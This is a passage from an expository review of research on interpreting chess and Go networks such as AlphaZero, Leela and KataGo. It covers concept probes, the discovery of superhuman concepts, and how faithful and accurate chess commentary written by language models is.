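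Even a calculation that the network uses may not decide its output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations from each layer of Leela's policy network straight into the part that chooses the move. This shows which move the network would prefer if the later layers contributed nothing. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the full network chose a different move. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the full network usually chose a quiet move instead.

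Jenner and colleagues' tests still found look-ahead in these puzzles, and the future moves still affected the probability of the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favoured safety too strongly. They changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network placed less weight on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. Changing the activations in random directions helped much less. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the original change solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

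Leela's policy and value outputs could also disagree. In 97% of the missed puzzles, the value network rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the policy's preferred move. An explanation of the policy's choice would therefore have been a poor guide to the value estimates.

Other recent studies first break the activations into features and then name them. *Position* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder as a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a set of mostly zero numbers. These numbers are the features, and a concept is a description that someone later attaches to one of them in words. A transcoder applies the same idea to the computation within a layer. *Chessformer* (2026) uses one on Maia-3, which belongs to a family of networks that predict human moves, and links each feature's activity to particular squares. Many of the features match familiar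 chess concepts, which is less surprising in a network that imitates people than it was in AlphaZero.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, decomposed a newer Leela network into features and tested some of their feature labels against explicit rules. A feature labelled "opponent's knight" was active on the opponent's knights and nowhere else. For a feature labelled as a checkmate threat by the opponent's queen, the rule held in 67% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases where the rule held.

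They also found a feature that was active mainly when the network's value was above 0.8, and another that was active mainly when it was below −0.8. These features may be useful for studying the network, but telling a player that the estimate is high because the "high value" feature is active would only repeat the estimate.

The main example is a position where White can checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen. The policy gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. When the researchers removed the feature that recorded White's pawn on g2, the probability rose to 90.6%, and taking the pawn off the board had almost the same effect. The finding about the network is convincing, but it doesn't teach players anything useful about chess because the pawn has nothing to do with the checkmate.

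According to Lin and colleagues, the pawn made the network overvalue White's defence, partly through a feature related to exchanging queens. The evidence for the queen-exchange feature's role is weaker. Suppressing it, even at twice the normal strength, raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 for the pawn feature. How the pawn led the network to miss the checkmate remains mostly unexplained.

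### What a list of known concepts leaves out

McGrath and colleagues also examined AlphaZero without giving it a list of concepts. For each layer, they approximated the 256 activations on every square as a sum of 36 recurring factors, displayed the factors on the board, and looked for a meaning. One early factor showed diagonal moves, and another counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most factors in later layers remained unexplained. The researchers might have chosen the wrong number of factors, or the factors might depend on earlier calculations in ways a picture of the board can't show.

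A probe could not have filled this gap, because someone has to define a concept and mark which training positions contain it before fitting a probe to it. Nobody can do this for a pattern that nobody has noticed. Adding more known concepts doesn't change this requirement.

A probe's mistakes can sometimes suggest what is missing. Among the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong, McGrath and colleagues found 12 in which the probe was far too favourable to White. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function could ignore this because its search would play out the exchange, but AlphaZero's network had to take it into account. The researchers could name the missing idea because chess players already know what it means to capture a queen. If the pattern had been unfamiliar, they might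 not have seen what the positions had in common.

Probes can still help a teacher choose which terms to use. If a probe can read king safety from a network's activations, and changing that representation shifts the value estimate as expected, an explanation can use the term with some confidence. Researchers can test a new pattern in the same way once someone has proposed it and marked examples, but the proposal has to come from another source, such as a search for unlabelled directions in the activations.

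## Finding concepts that human games do not contain

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap: concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts without naming them first. They represented machine knowledge (M) and human knowledge (H) as overlapping circles. A probe can only detect concepts in the overlap, but the researchers wanted concepts in M that lie outside H. They gave AlphaGo's move 37 as an example.

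A program may outplay people because it calculates more, because it combines familiar knowledge in new ways, or because it has knowledge that people lack. Schut and colleagues count only the last two as superhuman knowledge. In chess, it is hard to distinguish calculation from knowledge, since a player who sees far enough ahead can find a move without using any concept.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps someone solve a task and contains nothing irrelevant. To test whether a concept helps, they check whether another network can learn from it. To exclude irrelevant information, they represent the concept by a vector that uses as few activations as possible. Like McGrath and colleagues in their work with probes, they assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations.

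### Chosen lines against rejected lines

The search for concepts begins with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves. AlphaZero probably learned whatever separates the two versions late in training, so it is less likely to be elementary. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. AlphaZero searches the position. The researchers take its main line and a line that it rejected, one with a lower value estimate or fewer visits. If the two lines are nearly equal on both counts, they discard the pair, because the choice may have been arbitrary.
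2. They run the network on every position in both lines and record the activations at one layer. Call these z⁺ for the chosen line and z⁻ for the position at the same depth in the rejected line.
3. They add further rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later.
4. They look for the vector v with the smallest L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) that satisfies v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every depth. If a concept matters only to the side making the plan, they compare every second position.

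The problem is convex, and minimising the L1 norm tends to make most of the entries exactly zero.

Comparing two lines from the same starting position removes much of what would confuse an ordinary probe. If White has a passed pawn throughout both lines, the pawn is likely to contribute about equally to each side of the inequality and cancel out, leaving what is related to how the lines differ.

As printed, the formula has a loophole. The vector v = 0 satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible norm, so a working version needs some extra condition. One option is to require v · z⁺ to exceed v · z⁻ by at least 1. With that margin, here is an invented example for a layer with only two activations:

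| Depth | Chosen line, z⁺ | Rejected line, z⁻ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (5, 3) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (5, 2) | (2, 2) | (3, 0) |

If v is (a, b), the three conditions are 2a − b ≥ 1, 2a + b ≥ 1 and 3a ≥ 1. Adding the first two gives 4a ≥ 2, so a must be at least 0.5. The vector with the smallest norm is therefore (0.5, 0). It gives the chosen line scores of 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5, against 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0 for the rejected line. The vector (0.6, 0.1) also meets the conditions, but it uses the second activation, which the conditions don't require.

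A real layer has far more unknowns than conditions. Layer 19, one of the two that the researchers searched, has 16,384 activations, while a chosen line of ten positions with five rejected branches gives at most fifty comparisons. Some vector will therefore almost always fit, and one would usually fit even if the chosen and rejected lines were swapped, so finding a vector that fits is no evidence of a concept. Schut and colleagues accept that some or many of their vectors represent known concepts, or apply to only one position.

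A vector can also satisfy the comparisons without capturing a useful concept. AlphaZero prefers the chosen line because that line has higher value estimates, which the network computes from layer 19. A vector that only tracked "this side is winning" would therefore score the chosen line higher in almost any position. It would be as useless to a player as the "high value" feature that Lin and colleagues found in Leela.

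### Plans that gain something and plans that avoid it

Schut and colleagues call a plan active if it increases a concept, such as piece activity. They call it prophylactic, the chess term for preventive, if it avoids increasing a concept, as when a plan avoids losing a piece. For a prophylactic plan, the inequality becomes v · z⁺ ≤ v · z⁻.

A preventive move may only limit how much something grows. Suppose Black's threats measure 2 in the starting position, 3 at the end of the line White chose and 6 at the end of the line White rejected. The threats grew in both lines, but less in the one White chose. A player who studied only that line would see White allowing more threats and could easily miss the point of the plan, so the player needs to see the rejected line as well.

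For an unnamed vector, however, the calculation can't show whether White's plan is to build something up or to prevent its opposite. In the two-activation example, reversing the inequalities changes the solution from (0.5, 0) to (−0.5, 0), so increasing v is the same as avoiding −v. The sign has a meaning only if someone has already labelled the direction, for example as "danger to the king".

### Prototypes and the student network

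Once the researchers have a vector v, they look for its prototypes by running AlphaZero's search on many more positions. They keep the positions where the chosen line scores at least as high on v as a rejected line at every depth. Each prototype is a puzzle whose solution is AlphaZero's move.

Even a meaningless vector has prototypes, because some positions pass every comparison by chance. If each of ten comparisons were a coin flip, about one position in 1,024 would pass all ten, or nearly a hundred out of 100,000. The real share would be higher, because successive positions in a line resemble each other and the comparisons tend to succeed or fail together. The prototypes also need to have something in common that a learner can pick up, and the teachability filter tests for this.

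The student is an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, a copy of the network saved during training, because an untrained network couldn't learn chess from a few puzzles. The researchers choose the latest checkpoint whose preferred move matches that of the final network, the teacher, on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They then split the prototypes randomly into training and test sets. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's policy and the student's, so the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all moves, not only from its best move. Afterwards the researchers count how often the student and teacher prefer the same move on the test set.

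Any instruction from a much stronger network might help, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. In the plotted results, which use a checkpoint from 16,000 training iterations, students trained on the concept's prototypes improved much more on unseen prototypes than students trained on random positions. They could not have memorised the answers, because the test positions were new. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play.

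The same plots complicate this reading, because training on prototypes also improved the student's play on random positions more than training on random positions did. Some of the benefit therefore isn't specific to the concept, and the prototypes may just be better exercises. The researchers picked a student that got most of the prototypes wrong, so nearly every prototype had something to correct, whereas the student may already have known many of the moves in the random positions. Two further controls would help separate these effects: training on random positions that the student gets wrong equally often, and training on the prototypes of a random vector. According to the article, a random vector would bring no improvement, but the plotted comparison uses random positions.

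The filter should still filter out the "this side is winning" vector. Almost every position would be a prototype of it, so studying its prototypes would be no more instructive than studying a random sample of positions.

Schut and colleagues report that this stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. They give this figure alongside the rule for choosing a student, so it is unclear how many concepts failed because no checkpoint qualified and how many failed because the training didn't help. The figure measures how many poor candidates the first step produces, but not how reliable the remaining concepts are.

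### From a student network to a student

The student network is a convenient learner, but it differs from a grandmaster in important ways. It has the teacher's architecture and an earlier version of the teacher's weights, so its activations may already represent most of what the concept requires. In that case, training only has to make the policy use that information. A person starts from a different representation of chess. The network also receives exact probabilities for every legal move, and it can go through the same examples fifty times, whereas a person may tire or favour familiar openings.

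*Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), the preprint version, acknowledges that teaching another AI agent may be inherently different from teaching people. The filter could therefore keep a vector that a network learns through thousands of tiny adjustments but that no person could recognise, or reject one that a professional would grasp from a single well-chosen game. Since the filter removes most of the candidates, wrong rejections could be common without anyone noticing.

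*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that a machine's strategy spreads among people only if they can easily recognise that it is better, learn it from others and pass it on. Its counterexample is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which performs at a superhuman level but has not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold. The student network's test covers only part of these conditions, because a network can learn to prefer AlphaZero's move without being able to judge whether the plan is better, and it never has to explain the plan to another player.

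The test is still useful, because there is little reason to spend a grandmaster's time on prototypes if even a close relative of AlphaZero can't apply what it learns from one set of them to another. Four grandmasters later worked through prototypes that had passed both filters.

### Directions missing from human games

Human players may already know a concept that can be taught to them. To look for new concepts, Schut and colleagues compared the activations that AlphaZero's network produces on its own games with those it produces on grandmaster games. They used 17,184 positions and counted the independent directions in the activations, a number called the rank. For instance, the activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) all lie along one direction, so their rank is 1. Adding (1, 1) raises it to 2.

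| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19, last shared layer | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20, value | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21, value | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23, policy | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than the human games, a difference of about 5%. At least 412 independent directions in AlphaZero's sample are therefore missing from the human one. The number could be much larger, since the human games may also span directions that AlphaZero's don't. The researchers argue that a greater variety of boards doesn't explain the difference, because the input rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games.

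That last step is weaker than it looks, because the input rank doesn't count combinations of features. Suppose a board has two yes-or-no features. One set of games contains the boards (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another also contains (1, 1). Both sets have an input rank of 2. Now suppose the network computes a third number that is 1 only when both features are present. The first set still has a rank of 2, but the second has a rank of 3. The extra direction comes from an unusual combination of familiar features. Whether that counts as a new concept depends on whether the combination has a consequence worth knowing.

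The sample matters too. The researchers used more positions than the layer has activations, so the number of positions didn't cap the rank. But both ranks were about half the maximum, so they could rise with more games. Two separate samples of grandmaster games might also differ by a few hundred directions, and without that comparison it is hard to tell how unusual a difference of 412 is.

The rows for layers 20 and 21 are the most relevant to explaining the value estimate because those layers belong to the branch of the network that produces it. In these layers, the two kinds of games span almost the same number of directions, and at layer 20 the human games span all 64. The evidence that human games lack something comes from the shared layers and the policy, so the method is better suited to finding new plans than new reasons for a value estimate of 0.73.

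### The novelty score

Rank compares whole collections of games, and the second filter needs a score for each vector. The researchers apply singular value decomposition to the activations from each kind of game. This produces a list of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the activations they account for. They take the first k directions from one list, combine them to match v as closely as possible, and record the squared error that remains. The novelty score is

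error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

(The printed formula uses the wrong one of the two sets of directions that the decomposition returns. Only the other set has vectors of the same length as v, so this is probably a slip in notation.)

Suppose v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The leading directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) in human games, and (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) in AlphaZero's.

| k | Error, human games | Error, AlphaZero's games | Novelty score |
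|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

The researchers accept a vector only if its score is positive for every k they try. They use the same k for both kinds of game so that AlphaZero's higher rank does not determine the result. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Of 10,000 original vectors, about 240 would pass the teachability filter and about 175 would pass both filters.

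Nearly three quarters of the teachable vectors therefore counted as novel, a high share if novel concepts are rare. This may be partly because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games. A vector fitted to those positions may be easier to rebuild from them than from human games, even if it represents a familiar idea. Researchers could check this by scoring vectors for known concepts, or vectors extracted from human games with the same method. If most of those also counted as novel, the score would be measuring where a vector came from rather than whether its concept is new.

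Even a perfect score would only compare games, and players know many ideas that they seldom get to use. For example, queen sacrifices for long-term compensation are rare in grandmaster games, but grandmasters know about them. Schut and colleagues accept that a discovered concept may be closely related to known ones, such as material sacrifice or long-term weaknesses, but think it can still be new in how it applies to particular arrangements of pieces. That is a reasonable use of "new", but it makes novelty a matter of degree, and a professional would want to know which part of the concept is new.

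### Checks on concepts with known answers

Nobody has an answer key for an undiscovered concept, so the researchers tested the convex method on concepts that people had already labelled. They fitted vectors to 80% of the examples and checked how often the inequalities held on the rest. The preprint gives these results for layer 19:

| Labelled concept | Inequalities that held |
|---|---|
| Presence of a type of piece | 99% |
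| Terms from Stockfish's evaluation | 76% |
| Themes from the Strategic Test Suite | 92% |
| Openings | 100% |

The Strategic Test Suite is a collection of chess puzzles grouped by theme, with 100 positions for each. For types of piece, as few as ten examples were often enough for nearly full accuracy, which is useful because a discovered concept may have few clear examples. The method can therefore recover a concept when somebody supplies the right contrasts. In the search for new concepts, the contrasts come from AlphaZero's preferences, which may not all reflect one idea.

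The researchers also tested whether the network uses the labelled directions. They changed the activations z of a puzzle position to

(1 − α) z + αβ × (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) × v

where ‖z‖ is the length of z, α sets the size of the change, and β was 0.01. They call this amplifying the concept. If the theme is "square vacancy", amplifying its vector should help the policy find the accepted moves in square-vacancy puzzles. It did improve AlphaZero's results, and vectors with higher accuracy on the labelled test brought larger gains. The researchers report the gains relative to the original score, so a rise from 50% to 55% of puzzles would count as 10%.

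This is better evidence of faithfulness than a probe's accuracy, but with α = 0.2, the formula also shrinks the original activations to 80% of their size, while the concept vector it adds is only 0.2% as long as the original. The shrinking alone could change which move ranks first. More accurate vectors produce larger gains, which suggests that the direction matters, though those vectors may also belong to themes with easier puzzles. Shrinking the activations without adding anything, or adding a random direction of the same length, would settle whether the direction matters. Sandmann and colleagues used random directions as a control when they changed Leela's activations.

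Schut and colleagues applied amplification only to labelled themes and measured only its effect on the policy, so it doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the directions they discovered, or that any of these directions affects the value estimate. For a discovered vector v, the inequality v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ establishes only a correlation with AlphaZero's preference, but they write that the concept motivates the plan, which is a causal claim. To test it, they could remove v from the activations along the chosen line and check whether AlphaZero's preference for that line weakens more than when they remove a random direction of the same size.

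The method also looks for a single vector to explain each plan, though the researchers acknowledge that a plan may combine several concepts. The sparsest vector could then mix parts of two ideas, or capture only the one that is easiest to separate. Adding rejected lines from later moves gives the vector more conditions to meet, which is meant to reduce this risk.

### Repeating the search on other networks

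AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the extraction on the same network. But Schut and colleagues published all the prototypes from their human experiment, so anyone can check those moves with another engine. This tests whether a move is good, not whether the vector explains it. An open network such as Leela would allow a fuller test, and researchers could compare the prototypes from several networks, much as Chen and colleagues propose for interactions.

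*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) takes a related approach to an engine's preferred lines. Schut and colleagues solve a separate problem for every concept, while a sparse autoencoder learns all its features together. It rebuilds the activations h as Df, where f lists the features, none of them negative, and each column of D is a direction. Training reduces

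‖h − Df‖² + λ × (sum of the features)

The second term keeps most features at zero. Each feature has to help reconstruct activations from many positions, so it is less likely than a separately fitted vector to describe only one position. But someone still has to find out what each feature means and whether it affects the network's choice of move.

### A vector and some examples

Schut and colleagues' method gives a player a set of puzzles with AlphaZero's lines but does not state the pattern. The researchers see an advantage in this, because any description in ordinary language will resemble concepts that people already have, and a truly new concept may need a new word. Chess teachers often use themed puzzles too, but they normally know the theme.

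Two prototypes of one discovered concept show how much work remains. In one, White could develop a bishop to e3 at once, but AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black's pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. In one line White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White is better after this because Black's king is vulnerable with the pawn on h6, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7. In the other, AlphaZero plays its queen to d2 to keep a black knight out of e4, and later pushes a pawn to b4 even though its own king is nearby on b1.

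Schut and colleagues say the two positions share the use of tactical motifs against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, but admit that the exact similarity may not be clear. Their description would fit a large share of good chess games, so it can't help a player decide whether the concept applies in a new game. The condition about the h6 pawn is much more useful, but it comes from analysing one line, and nothing in the second puzzle corresponds to it.

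The chess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different doubt about the first puzzle. It suggests that people often know a concept and spot it in a position, but reject the move because they miss something in the variations. On this view, AlphaZero finds the bishop move because it calculates better. The student networks partly answer this doubt, because they choose moves without search and still improved on unseen prototypes. However, Jenner and colleagues found learned look-ahead inside Leela's network, so the students may have learned some too. The result also covers many vectors, so it doesn't show that this puzzle depends on a concept more than on calculation.

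The researchers clarify what a vector means by connecting it in a graph to vectors for known concepts, taken from Stockfish's terms and the themes of the Strategic Test Suite. The weight of each link reflects how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. For the concept in these two puzzles, the graph has a positive link from the concept to White's space, the area that White controls, and a negative link from White's space to the concept. The researchers read this as a plan to gain space, which is more likely when White has little to begin with. Positive links also run in both directions between the concept and recapturing, perhaps because the plan wins back material later.

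The links give a player familiar words to start from, but gaining space and recapturing pieces are too common in chess to show what is new about the concept. If the concept is new because of how it combines old ideas, a list of those ideas leaves out the combination, much as Shapley credits for individual stones leave out how the stones work together. The graph also has no term for anything that known concepts cannot express.

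Researchers could narrow down what v represents by editing the positions. They could put the h6 pawn back on h7, run both lines through the network again, and see whether v still separates them. They could also make the same change in other prototypes and in positions where the concept seems to be absent. If v repeatedly responded to a weakened king's shelter before a sacrifice, a teacher could state that condition and test it in new games. If moving the pawn made no difference, the explanation about h6 might still be sound chess advice, but it would not describe what v represents.

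## Commentary written by language models

Schut and colleagues' prototypes give a player examples without words. A language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, can write commentary. If a player asks it why a value network rates White's position at 0.73, it will produce a paragraph about space, weak squares and the initiative. But a different network produced the 0.73. Unless something connects the two networks, the paragraph is a guess at how the value network computed that number, like the output of the text generator in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. Commentary is therefore the clearest case of an explanation that can be plausible without being faithful.

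### Three ways to involve the engine

The design with the weakest link between commentary and engine learns its wording from human comments and uses the engine only for scores. *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* (Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues, 2018) describes a system trained on comments posted online. Its inputs described the move, the threats on the board and an engine's evaluations. A model trained this way learns what people tend to write about moves with similar features. If they usually explain a certain retreat as a way to protect a pawn, the model will tend to give that reason too, even if the engine's score depended on something else.

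*Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also combines a language model with a chess engine. A language model given an evaluation and a main line can copy the evaluation and name a sound reply, but it has to supply the reason itself because engine output doesn't contain one. For example, in the Go commentary data that Ananthula and Kumarappan used, KataGo's labels for one position at move 5 gave Black's win rate (29.2%), the score difference, the phase of the game, the urgency and the best move, R3. A commentator could report all five correctly and still invent the reason for R3.

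Kim, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, combined a language model with concepts extracted from a chess engine's internal representations. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, point out that this system comments on a given move rather than choosing one. If the extracted concepts show that White's king safety improves after the move, the comment can mention king safety on the basis of the network's activations. But if the comment says White is better *because* its king is safe, the language model has supplied that causal claim itself.

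| What the language model works from | What the engine contributes | What the language model may invent |
|---|---|---|
| Human comments, with engine scores as an input | Scores | The facts and the reason |
| An evaluation and a main line | The verdict and some good moves | The reason |
| Concepts extracted from the engine | Terms that match something inside it | Which concept mattered, and how |

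*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes LLAMIA, a newer kind of system that connects the language model to the chess network's internal representation instead of using a list of concepts. When features such as king safety or pawn structure shift abruptly in that representation, LLAMIA writes a paragraph about the move, though it may still explain the move incorrectly. It writes a single clause about a routine move.

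### Checking a comment claim by claim

Before asking whether a comment is faithful, one can ask whether it is true. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, built a test for this called ACT-Eval. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5.4, splits the comment into single claims and then into sub-claims that can be checked one at a time. Each claim carries the moves that lead to the position it describes.
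2. A smaller model labels each claim by type, such as piece placement, threat or comparison of moves.
3. GPT-5.4 acts as judge and has to use at least one of more than fifteen chess tools. Simple board checkers settle whether a square is attacked, a move is legal or a file is open. Stockfish settles whether a move is good or better than another. A claim passes only if all its sub-claims do.
4. For 125 positions with expert annotations, the judge counts how many of the expert's ideas the comment covers.

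The error rate excludes purely strategic claims that no tool can check, such as that a bishop stands on its most active square.

One comment in the paper praises a queen move to e4, saying that it centralises the queen, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares to invade along the e-file. Only the first of these claims is true, though the comment reads like ordinary annotation. The queen on e4 does not attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file.

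Hebbar and colleagues asked six language models to explain 325 moves to an intermediate player. The moves came from a classic textbook, the 2026 Candidates Tournament, and positions where a strong amateur was likely to make a mistake. Four of the models wrote a second set of comments with access to the chess tools.

| Model | Wrong sub-claims, no tools | Wrong sub-claims, with tools | Expert ideas covered, no tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
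|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | – | 16.0% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | – | 13.9% | – |

Tools reduced errors for every model that had them. The improvement looks smaller when counted by whole claims. The share of GPT-5.4's claims that passed rose only from 53.9% to 59.4%, and Gemini's stayed at about 74%. This may be partly because some comments put more detail into each claim, and one wrong sub-claim fails the whole claim.

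The true error rates may be higher than those in the table. Four chess players checked 50 of the claims and agreed with 83–94% of the judge's "incorrect" verdicts but only 14–57% of its "correct" ones, so the judge was missing errors. It also rejected some valid claims. One comment said that White could not prevent a knight from reaching b4. The judge marked this wrong because the knight could still go there after several white replies, which actually supports the claim.

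Without a chess tool, a language model judge does much worse, because it cannot check the chess and has to rely on how convincing the comment sounds. Kim and colleagues scored comments with a language model that was given a human reference comment and raw engine output. When Hebbar and colleagues applied this method to 264 comments in which at least half the checkable sub-claims were wrong, it still gave 40% of them at least 4 out of 5 for relevance.

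The results for good and bad moves show how easily a language model can base its commentary on an engine's verdict. In a test of 265 moves, including 41 clear mistakes, GPT-5.4 without tools criticised 39 moves, of which only 5 were actually bad. With tools, it criticised 43 and caught all 41 mistakes. Hebbar and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the model's use of engine evidence rather than better chess judgement. Stockfish also supplied the correct labels, so the model with tools could consult the same engine that was used to grade it. A player could trust the verdicts in the comments written with tools, but this measure gives no reason to trust the explanations.

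### A true comment can miss the reason

Even a comment without errors may not explain the point of the move. In one of Hebbar and colleagues' positions, Black checks with the queen on h4. White's king must go to g1, because blocking with the bishop allows immediate checkmate. Black's rook then captures the bishop on g2 with check. This clears the diagonal between the two queens, and Black wins White's queen on e7.

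One model's comment describes the check as the strongest move and as driving Black's attack on the exposed king, and it mentions threats on h2. Hebbar and colleagues consider its individual claims defensible and its verdict correct. But the comment never mentions the rook capture, so a player who studied it would not learn how to win the queen.

ACT-Eval detects this omission because an expert had written the idea down, so it can't detect the omission of a pattern that no expert knows. A comment that correctly described such a pattern would earn no credit for covering expert ideas, and if the pattern were purely strategic, the tools couldn't confirm it either. A perfect score would therefore show that a comment is accurate and covers what experts already see, which is what a club player needs but not enough for a professional looking for new knowledge.

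The test also does not measure whether a comment is faithful to the network. "White's rook controls the open file" can be true even if the value estimate depends on something else. During the ring attacks on KataGo, "the ring is safe" would have been faithful to the network but false. A board checker can determine whether either comment is true, but not whether it is faithful.

Researchers could test whether a comment is faithful to the network by changing the feature of the position that it cites. For a comment that the check on h4 works because White's queen stands on e7, a researcher could move that queen off the diagonal and run the network again. If the network's preference for the check over Black's other moves hardly changes, the preference probably did not depend on the stated reason, even though the tactic is real.

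### Rewarding the move but not the reason

One apparent solution is to have the same model choose the move and explain it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, states that learning from superhuman models has become more accessible because models can now explain their reasoning in English. It cites *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), in which Ma, Li and colleagues trained a language model called LoGos to play Go.

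LoGos first learned from 10 million positions that KataGo had analysed, about 100,000 human comments, and worked examples of reasoning in mathematics and programming. It then practised choosing moves. For each position it wrote out its reasoning, a move and a win rate, and received a reward based on KataGo's ranking of the move:

| LoGos's answer | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|
| KataGo's first choice | 1.0 |
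| Second or third choice | Just under 0.8 |
| Fourth to tenth choice | Just under 0.6 |
| Any other move, correct format | 0.1 |
| Wrong format | 0 |

An inaccurate win rate prediction slightly lowers the reward. For example, an error of 5 percentage points on KataGo's first choice lowers it from 1.0 to about 0.97.

The formula has no term for the reasoning. Suppose LoGos writes two answers with the same move and the same win rate. One says the move saves a weak group, and the other says the group was never in danger. Both receive the same reward, even though at least one is wrong. Training would favour true reasoning only as far as it helps the model find better moves. It might well help, since a model that misreads the board will probably choose badly, but the reward does not distinguish a useful calculation from a remark that has no influence on the choice.

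In a sample answer, LoGos rates R14 as reasonable but chooses R8, which "seems to offer more advantages". Its stated reason is that White has already invested in the lower right corner. Like a vague human comment, this explanation gives a player little to test or reuse.

Ma and colleagues describe LoGos as comparable to professional players. On their benchmark, the smaller version chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.1% of the time. This standard is lenient, because a model that imitates beginners reached 67.4%. Even if LoGos does play at a professional level, that is still below superhuman strength. LoGos learned from KataGo's moves and win rates and has no access to KataGo's activations, so its commentary cannot be taken as an account of why KataGo prefers a move.

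### A strong player that writes its own explanations

Bhaskar and colleagues connected the two kinds of network more closely in QUEEN, a chess program from October 2026. It combines a Leela network with a small language model, with extra layers that let the language model use Leela's activations at every word it writes.

Training had three stages. First, the language model learned to answer questions about the board from Leela's activations, such as which pieces attack d5 now or after up to eight further moves. It reached 96% accuracy on the hardest type of question, which was about captures, checks and attacks in future positions. Second, it learned the form of an explanation from 8,402 examples written by GPT-5.6-Sol, a much larger language model. Each example contains an analysis, a best move, a main line, other promising moves and an evaluation.

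The third stage consisted of seven rounds of self-improvement. QUEEN proposed three moves in a position and explained the positions they led to. Another language model merged the three explanations into one for the original position. The researchers kept the merged explanation only if Stockfish rated its main line above QUEEN's earlier one, and they trained QUEEN on the explanations they kept. QUEEN thus learned to anticipate in one pass what it had previously found by looking a move ahead.

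QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2730. The estimate is rough because it comes from 32 games against eight engine opponents. GPT-5.6-Sol reached 2071 in the same test. In ordinary positions, 97.1% of QUEEN's first moves were sound, meaning that they lowered the expected win rate by less than 10 percentage points. However, a player following its main lines would meet an unsound move in about a third of them (33.4%).

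Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol grade the prose from 1 to 5. "Structure" refers to the moves and variations discussed, and "concepts" refers to whether terms such as fork or outpost fit the position.

| Model | Structure | Concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
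| C1-4B | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

A comment's fluency is evidently no guide to how well the model that wrote it plays chess. C1-4B, an earlier model that explains chess, lost all 32 of its games but still scored 4.94 for fluency, while the strongest player in the table has the lowest fluency score.

QUEEN's score for concepts, the one that matters most to a player who wants to learn a pattern, falls between 2 and 3. Under the grading instructions, a 3 means serious errors about motifs that leave the overall verdict intact, and a 2 means that most of the response consists of such errors. In a sample explanation, QUEEN describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8. The researchers suspect that repeated merging passes such errors on, and that self-improvement cannot teach QUEEN to describe motifs it has not seen described in words.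 If so, the method is poorly suited to describing unfamiliar patterns.

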